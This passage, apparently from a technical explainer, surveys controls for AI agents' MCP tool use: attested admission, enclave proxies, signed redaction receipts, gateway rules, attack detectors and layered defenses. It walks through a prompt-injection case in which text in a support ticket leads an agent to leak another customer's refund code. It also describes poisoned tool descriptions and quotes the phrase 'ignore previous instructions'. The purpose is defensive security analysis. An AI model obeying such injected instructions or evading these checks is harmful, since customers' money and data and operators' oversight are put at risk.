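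In Metere's scheme for server admission, "attested" means backed by a signed statement, with no special hardware involved. The server publishes a short document stating its identity and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the first call, the host checks that it trusts the signer, that the signer may vouch for that class of data, and that the signature is valid. Even then, the agent can use only the tools on the operator's approved list for that server.

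The document can optionally list the host names where it is valid. Without that list, an attacker could copy the document to another server. The scheme cannot yet revoke individual documents. The signature does not cover tool descriptions, so an admitted server can still change them. Metere built the system to use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such document. For that server, the protection comes from the operator's decision to register it and from the list of permitted tools.

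### A proxy whose operator cannot read the traffic

Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that does not require users to trust its operator. The part that handles plaintext runs in an enclave, an area of a machine that the processor isolates even from the machine's administrator. Before sending anything, the client uses remote attestation to verify which program is running there:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code and records a signed description of the build in a public log.
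2. The client's owner reviews the code, builds the program and saves its measurement, a hash that identifies this exact version.
3. When the client connects, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement of the running program, a random value from the client and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate.
4. A small program on the client's machine compares these values with the expected ones and sends the request only if they match.
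5. The enclave forwards the request, unchanged, to one of the providers built into its program.

The random value prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. The certificate hash ensures that the client's TLS connection ends inside the enclave and not in another program on the same machine.

In the researchers' tests, a hostile operator of an ordinary router could change tool calls, substitute look-alike software packages, wait for a chosen trigger before attacking, and collect secrets. AEGIS blocked all four attacks and added about six milliseconds to each request. Its operator can still refuse to carry messages and can see their length, timing and token count.

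Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to judge whether that program is safe. The part of AEGIS that handles plaintext has only 851 lines, so a review is realistic. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them; one found eight and the other found all ten. The design also assumes that the hardware is sound and the model provider is honest, so it would not have prevented the thefts that Dragos discovered.

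AEGIS can be this small because it never changes a message, whereas a security gateway has to apply policies, attach credentials and remove private data. The company could run its whole gateway in an enclave, but it would then have to review a much larger program and approve a new measurement after every update. This is most worthwhile when an outside firm runs the gateway. If the company runs its own, attestation mainly protects against its cloud provider or a rogue administrator.

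### Signatures and a proxy that redacts

An end-to-end signature lets the agent check a message even if it has passed through several proxies. The vendor hashes the complete result, producing a short value that changes if any character changes, and signs that value with its private key. The agent recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the vendor's public key.

Suppose a customer has put a PIN in a ticket, and the gateway removes it:

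```text
Vendor signs the hash of:   "My PIN is 4821. Please refund me."
Agent computes the hash of: "My PIN is [removed]. Please refund me."
Result:                     the hashes differ and the signature fails
```

When the gateway redacts private data from a signed message, it breaks the signature, so the agent cannot distinguish the redaction from an attack. If the agent rejects messages with broken signatures, the gateway can no longer protect private data this way, but if it accepts them, an intruder can change messages too.

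The vendor could leave the ticket's text out of the signature using HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing selected parts of a message. Guan notes that such a signature remains valid only if the changes are limited to the parts that the signer leaves out. But an intruder would put instructions for the model in the ticket's text, so that is the most important part to sign.

Alternatively, the gateway could verify the vendor's signature, redact the text and sign the new version itself. This is simple and protects the message from intruders on both connections. But the agent has to trust the gateway completely, because a malicious gateway could sign an invented ticket.

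Guan's *AEX* is a proposed protocol for model APIs that keeps signed evidence of an output before and after a proxy changes it. The source signs a hash of its original output. A proxy that changes the output adds a signed receipt linking the original hash to the hash of the new version. The client accepts the result only if the receipts connect the two hashes and come from proxies it trusts. The client can also make the signatures mandatory, so that nobody can bypass the check by removing them. The same method could work for MCP results.

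A receipt shows who changed the message but does not prove that the change was reasonable. The gateway could add a sentence while removing the PIN, and its receipt would still be valid. An auditor with access to the original could find the extra sentence later, but the agent could not.

Redaction also makes streamed output harder to verify. AEX lets a client verify an unmodified stream in stages, but once a proxy has changed the stream, the client can verify only the complete output. Xie and colleagues warn that a coding agent may act on an early tool call before the stream ends. An agent that receives redacted streams should therefore wait for the final check before it runs anything.

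These signatures are still mostly a proposal. Guan tested a prototype locally, and Liu and colleagues found no major model provider that signs its responses, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

Anyone who adopts receipts for redacted tickets should also make sure the original hash does not reveal what the gateway removed. In the example, the agent has that hash and the whole sentence except four digits, so a program could try the 10,000 possible PINs until one produced the right hash. The vendor can prevent this by placing a long random value next to the private data before signing, and the gateway can then remove both.

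## What mediation can and cannot guarantee

Even if the vendor has signed every ticket and the gateway has signed every redaction, the agent can still do something harmful with what it reads. A company that installs a proxy usually hopes to rule this out. It can conclude that its agent's tool use is safe only if four things are true:

1. Every relevant effect passes through the proxy.
2. Nobody has compromised the proxy.
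3. The proxy judges the same request that the server carries out.
4. The message contains enough to tell a harmful call from a harmless one.

A proxy misses activity when a local server opens files without sending an MCP message, or when an employee connects a client directly to the vendor. An intruder can also take control of the proxy through a software flaw or a stolen password. The old agentgateway bugs let servers carry out requests that the proxy had not fully checked against its policy.

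Engineers can fix these faults. For one resource, such as the help desk, they can build something close to Anderson's reference monitor. But even a proxy without these faults can approve a harmful call if nothing in the message shows the harm.

### What a fixed rule can ensure

A fixed rule can ensure that the support agent never calls `delete_ticket` through the company's gateway. As long as the gateway works correctly, this holds whichever model the agent uses and however an attack is worded.

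Instructions in a prompt are much less reliable than a proxy. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks designed to get them to use a tool outside their role. The prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. These rates may be higher than in normal use, because the test forced the models to choose a tool every time.

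Like the company's gateway, Uppala's proxy filters the tool list and checks every call, which by design reduces the rate of calls to unpermitted tools to zero. That rate does not include harmful calls to permitted tools. Uppala also notes that the proxy does not protect against a stolen signing key, poisoned tool descriptions or a second agent with broader permissions.

Rules can also control access to individual records and fields. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that identifies the operation, records and fields involved in each call. The data's owner sets limits for all agents, and a policy for a particular agent can only tighten them. The proxy can restrict a query before it runs, remove fields from the result, or hold a call until someone approves it.

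The researchers tested agents with and without this proxy on 71 tasks, using four models and imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking workplace requests. Every agent in the main comparison also had written rules for handling data. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. The proxy reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

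It also reduced the share of tasks the agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost work was unsafe, though, and the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points.

The proxy can guarantee that a field is missing from a response, but not that the agent won't work out what the field contained. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value from other information and included it in its answer, although the model had never received that value. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering.

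Rules about fields also require a description of each tool's results, which most servers do not provide. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Someone has to write and maintain the descriptions for the others.

### A permitted reply that leaks another ticket

Suppose the help desk sends refund codes to customers, and anyone who has a code can redeem it. The agent is working through the night's tickets and makes this call:

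```json
{
  "name": "post_reply",
  "arguments": {
    "ticket_id": "8812",
    "text": "Your refund code is KX-4417."
  }
}
```

Whether this reply is harmful depends on where the agent found the code:

| | Ordinary refund | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent read the code | Ticket 8812 | Ticket 8790, from another customer |
| Why it sent the code | The company had approved this customer's refund | Text in ticket 8812 told it to include the last code it had read |
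| Gateway's verdict on the reply | Allow | Allow |
| Result | The customer gets their own money | The customer gets someone else's money |

The arguments are identical in both cases, so a policy that checks only this message must return the same verdict for both. It either lets the code leak or blocks an ordinary refund. A better classifier would have the same problem, and so would a human reviewer who saw only the reply. An approval screen would be more useful if it also showed where the code came from.

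Some harmful messages contain evidence, but it can be hard to recognize. For example, the agent could spell out a code in words or translate the sentence around it, and a filter that looks for the usual format would miss it. Millstone and colleagues describe rules that hide patterns in free text as only "best effort".

Whether a permitted email serves the user can also depend on facts that no tool has recorded. For example, if the agent promises a customer a replacement, the gateway cannot determine from the text whether a manager agreed to it.

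### What a history of calls adds

The gateway could catch the leak by keeping a record of the results it has forwarded. A rule could then block any reply to one customer that contains a code from another customer's ticket. The gateway forwarded ticket 8790 before the agent posted its reply, so it would find KX-4417 in its records.

To apply this rule, the gateway needs a task identifier from the host and a record of which customer each ticket belongs to. Metere points out that MCP also has no field for a server to declare how sensitive its data is or what data it may receive. The protocol therefore doesn't support information-flow control, which restricts where data can go based on its source. The gateway would have to maintain its own labels, and storing the results would give an intruder more to steal.

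The order of the records matters too. If an agent may refund at most €100 a day and sends two €60 refunds at the same moment, a gateway that checks both before recording either will approve both. Millstone and colleagues therefore require a complete, ordered history and one decision at a time for related calls. The software they released doesn't run rules based on history, so their results do not show how well such rules work.

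Even a complete record of the gateway's traffic would miss the configuration file, which the model read over stdio. The agent could also reword another customer's complaint so that no phrase matches. The rule would wrongly block some replies, for example when one person has opened two tickets from different email addresses. The record shows where a code came from, but not whether its owner agreed to share it.

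Once the agent has read one customer's ticket, a stricter rule could block replies to all other customers until the host clears the model's context. This would work however the agent phrased its reply. Better still, the host could start every ticket with an empty context, and the gateway could limit each task to one ticket. The limit is necessary because an instruction in ticket 8812 could otherwise lead the agent to open ticket 8790 again.

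These measures keep private data, untrusted content and external communication from coming together, a combination that Millstone and colleagues, following an earlier writer, call the "lethal trifecta". Here the agent still reads an untrusted ticket and sends a reply, but it no longer has another customer's data to include in that reply.

### Searching whole sessions for attacks

A detector can also look for patterns across a session that nobody has written into a rule. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) tested several detectors on two main collections of recorded sessions. RAS-Eval contains 605 ordinary sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an attacker changed a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. ATBench contains 502 safe and 497 unsafe sessions, with a wider range of attacks.

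Some detectors used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response. Others used the text of the arguments and results, which a language model had converted into numbers. Zavrak scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The way Zavrak divided RAS-Eval into training and test sessions made a large difference. These are the scores for one type of neural network:

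| Information used | Random division | Test tasks absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A random split can put sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets, so a detector can learn to recognize the task instead of the attack. Most of the metadata detector's apparent ability to detect attacks disappeared when it was tested on new tasks. A company should therefore ask how a vendor split its data before relying on a high score.

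The best detector on RAS-Eval was XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. With text as input, it scored 0.975 on new tasks, caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and raised false alarms on 7.1% of ordinary ones. On ATBench, it caught only 64.3% of attacked sessions and raised false alarms on 27.4% of ordinary ones.

Even the better error rates would create a lot of work where attacks are rare. If 10 of the company's 10,000 daily sessions were attacks, the detector would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 709 ordinary sessions, so only about 1 alarm in 78 would be real.

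Attacks that changed only a tool's input were the hardest to detect. In one test, a neural network caught 36.8% of 57 such sessions, compared with 86.9% of sessions in which both inputs and outputs had changed. The leaked refund code would probably be hard to detect too, because the only sign of it is a short argument that looks normal.

The RAS-Eval results may also be too favorable. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the ordinary sessions came from eight, so a detector could partly have learned to recognize that model's writing style, as Zavrak acknowledges. The detectors need the complete session, so they can help an investigator afterward but cannot stop a reply from going out.

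### Showing the model fewer tools

A gateway can also make the model less likely to propose a harmful call. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared gateways that list every tool at the start with gateways that let the agent search for tools and reveal them on request. The benchmark has 524 tasks, and the main experiments used 450 of them, covering customer relations, finance and travel. The study tested seven gateways, with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added.

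A direct attack puts the malicious request in the user's prompt, while an indirect attack puts it in a tool or in data that the agent reads. The table shows average results when no irrelevant tools are present. The OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw are programs that run the agent.

| Agent program and model | Gateway design | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
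|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 | Lists all tools | 75.3% | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.1 | Reveals on request | 47.5% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | Lists all tools | 87.2% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | Reveals on request | 85.1% | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | Lists all tools | 86.7% | 49.2% | 42.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | Reveals on request | 71.8% | 39.8% | 15.6% |

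The low attack rates for GPT-5.1 with the OpenAI program are misleading because the model had trouble searching for tools, so it often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. With one gateway, Enkrypt, it completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks. The GPT-5.4 results are a fairer comparison because the model completed about the same share of ordinary tasks under both designs. With that model, revealing tools on request still reduced successful indirect attacks by about a third.

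Almost all of that reduction came from attacks hidden in tools. With GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded about 31% of the time when gateways revealed tools on request. When gateways listed every tool, the rate fell from 53.9% to 45.1% as the number of irrelevant tools grew. For attacks hidden in data, success rates under the two designs stayed within about three percentage points of each other. Ticket 8812 is an attack hidden in data, so the company shouldn't expect a different tool list to protect against it.

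The details of each gateway mattered as much as the general design. Among the gateways that reveal tools on request, attacks hidden in tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions, which often keeps the malicious part from reaching the model but doesn't involve recognizing an attack.

Revealing tools on request also saves tokens and time when there are many tools. With GPT-5.4 and 1,500 irrelevant tools, gateways that listed everything used an average of 233,300 tokens per turn and took 64.1 seconds per task, while those that revealed tools on request used 12,600 tokens and took 38.7 seconds. Without irrelevant tools, listing everything was faster, at 20.8 seconds against 30.1.

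Zheng and colleagues ran each main experiment once. They generally left the gateways in their default configuration, so the results do not show how well a carefully written policy would work. Agentgateway, for example, allowed 46% of indirect attacks with GPT-5.4, but it permits every tool by default.

### The case for the gateway as the main control

A company can change a gateway much more easily than it can change every tool server. If the help-desk vendor discloses a flaw in `post_reply`, the company can block that tool for all its agents within minutes, even if the vendor takes weeks to release a patch. The gateway's rules still apply when a team changes its model or writes a careless prompt.

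Internally, Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind a gateway that authenticates and authorizes callers, limits their request rates and keeps logs. Microsoft says that using one gateway leaves only one perimeter to manage. Security staff can also respond in stages, for example by blocking destructive actions while still letting agents read data.

The argument for using a security proxy is strong because so many tool servers don't check their callers, and a company can't realistically expect every team and vendor to write equally good controls.

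In addition to the gateway, Microsoft runs local servers in containers, restricts their outgoing connections and has clients ask users before making changes. Its account mixes current practice with goals, such as automatically detecting unknown servers, and gives no figures for how many attacks the program has stopped.

### The case for controls elsewhere

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* recommends placing each control at the "earliest trustworthy enforcement point". Of about 30 MCP vulnerabilities disclosed in the first 60 days of 2026, 13 let a tool's arguments reach a command shell or similar interpreter. The server's developer can fix such a flaw completely by passing the arguments as plain data. A gateway can only check the arguments for suspicious characters, without information about how the server will use those arguments.

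Six more of those vulnerabilities affected testing tools and other management software, which a gateway may not cover. The article describes four layers of control and concludes that a gateway contributes to only two of them, and only partly. One of the two involves comparing tool descriptions with approved versions, a task the article itself assigns to the gateway.

The operating system is a better place than a network gateway to check actions on the local machine. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts its gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the agent cannot use the machine's services without passing through it. This would cover local tools whose calls never reach a network gateway. But one of its six checks still searches arguments for known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can try to rephrase. Moving a check into the kernel makes it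 harder to bypass but doesn't give it better evidence about the purpose of a call.

Two papers try to assign each threat to a layer. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, use a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. They rate their confidence in each control by whether developers can test it and whether an attacker can get around it without exploiting a bug:

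| Main layer | Risks | Confidence in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed secrets, excessive permissions, weak authentication | High |
| Server | Compromised software dependencies, command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing logs, unapproved servers | Medium |
| Protocol | Poisoned tools, subverted intentions, excessive sharing of context | Low |

Krakauer and Schaad argue that better server code cannot remove the three protocol risks, because MCP delivers data and instructions to the model together. They tested the framework on a company's file-transfer server, whose developers had tried to wrap outside content in markers that showed its source. This failed because the protocol does not carry or recognize such markers.

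A new protocol field would be more useful if a gateway or host used it to enforce a rule than if only the model read it, since the model could ignore it. For example, if the vendor labeled every ticket with its customer, the gateway could apply the history rule without maintaining its own labels.

The framework takes a server developer's point of view, and its authors tested it on only one project, in which they took part. They describe its assignments as reproducible but don't report anyone else applying it. The five server entries therefore don't prove that half of a company's security effort should go to the server.

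*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns 49 attacks to the layer that could stop each one first: 13 to the host, 11 to the client, 9 to the model provider, 6 to the server, 6 to the registry and supply chain, and 4 to the network. It also assigns each attack a second layer in case the first fails. For instance, if a server turns malicious after approval, there may have been nothing suspicious for the registry to detect, but the host can still detect the change at runtime.

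Krakauer and Schaad assign tool poisoning to the protocol, because a server's developer cannot control what other servers put in the shared context, while Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign it to the registry, where someone can inspect a tool before anyone uses it. A gateway that stores approved descriptions can help with later changes to them, but neither paper treats the gateway as the main place to solve the problem.

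Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared 13 existing defenses. None covered more than 38% of the host attacks or 36% of the client attacks. These figures count the attacks a defense is positioned to address, whether or not it stops them. They are approximate, because the paper's text credits only one defense with any network coverage while its table credits three. The researchers note that gateways and other forms of isolation limit the damage from misuse but do not detect malicious intent.

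For the support company, the gateway is the best place for rules about which agent may call which remote tool. It should not be the only protection for the tickets and files, because other controls have information or authority that it lacks. The vendor can enforce Maya's permissions on each record, the operating system can protect the configuration file, and the host can keep one customer's data out of the next customer's task.

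### What the checks cost

Simple checks add little delay. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to filter a tool list, and a local proxy in *SchemaCaps* (2026) added 0.47 milliseconds per call. Neither test included a real network connection.

Other decisions take much longer. When a tool changes, the *SchemaCaps* proxy checks whether the new version gives the agent more power. The check took a median of 22 milliseconds but 10.5 seconds in the worst case, and the proxy holds other calls during the check. Running tools in temporary sandboxes added 50 to 200 milliseconds per call in the tests that InfoQ describes. A person working with the agent might notice that delay, but it would hardly affect an overnight job.

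False alarms take up staff time and can make a control less effective. If a gateway asks for approval whenever a tool description changes, reviewers may start approving changes without reading them. InfoQ suggests approving cosmetic changes automatically and sending only important ones to a person. The company should be careful about what it counts as cosmetic, because one new sentence in a description can contain an instruction for the model.

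Blocking useful data also causes problems. The developers of the file-transfer server that Krakauer and Schaad studied decided not to hide sensitive fields in production because users needed them. Employees may also be more likely to bypass the gateway if a company's rules are too strict.

A central gateway is also a single point of failure. If it stops, every agent that depends on it loses its tools. Spare copies help when one machine crashes, but not when the company sends the same faulty rule to all of them. Testing a new rule on one copy first would limit the damage. Spare copies also do not protect against an intruder who steals an administrator's password, since the password probably works on every copy.

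The Agentic AI Foundation recommends combining a gateway with a sandbox to create "two barriers". The sandbox can keep restricting the file server even if the gateway is down or under an intruder's control. This works best if the two are managed from different accounts, so that an intruder with one stolen password cannot remove both.
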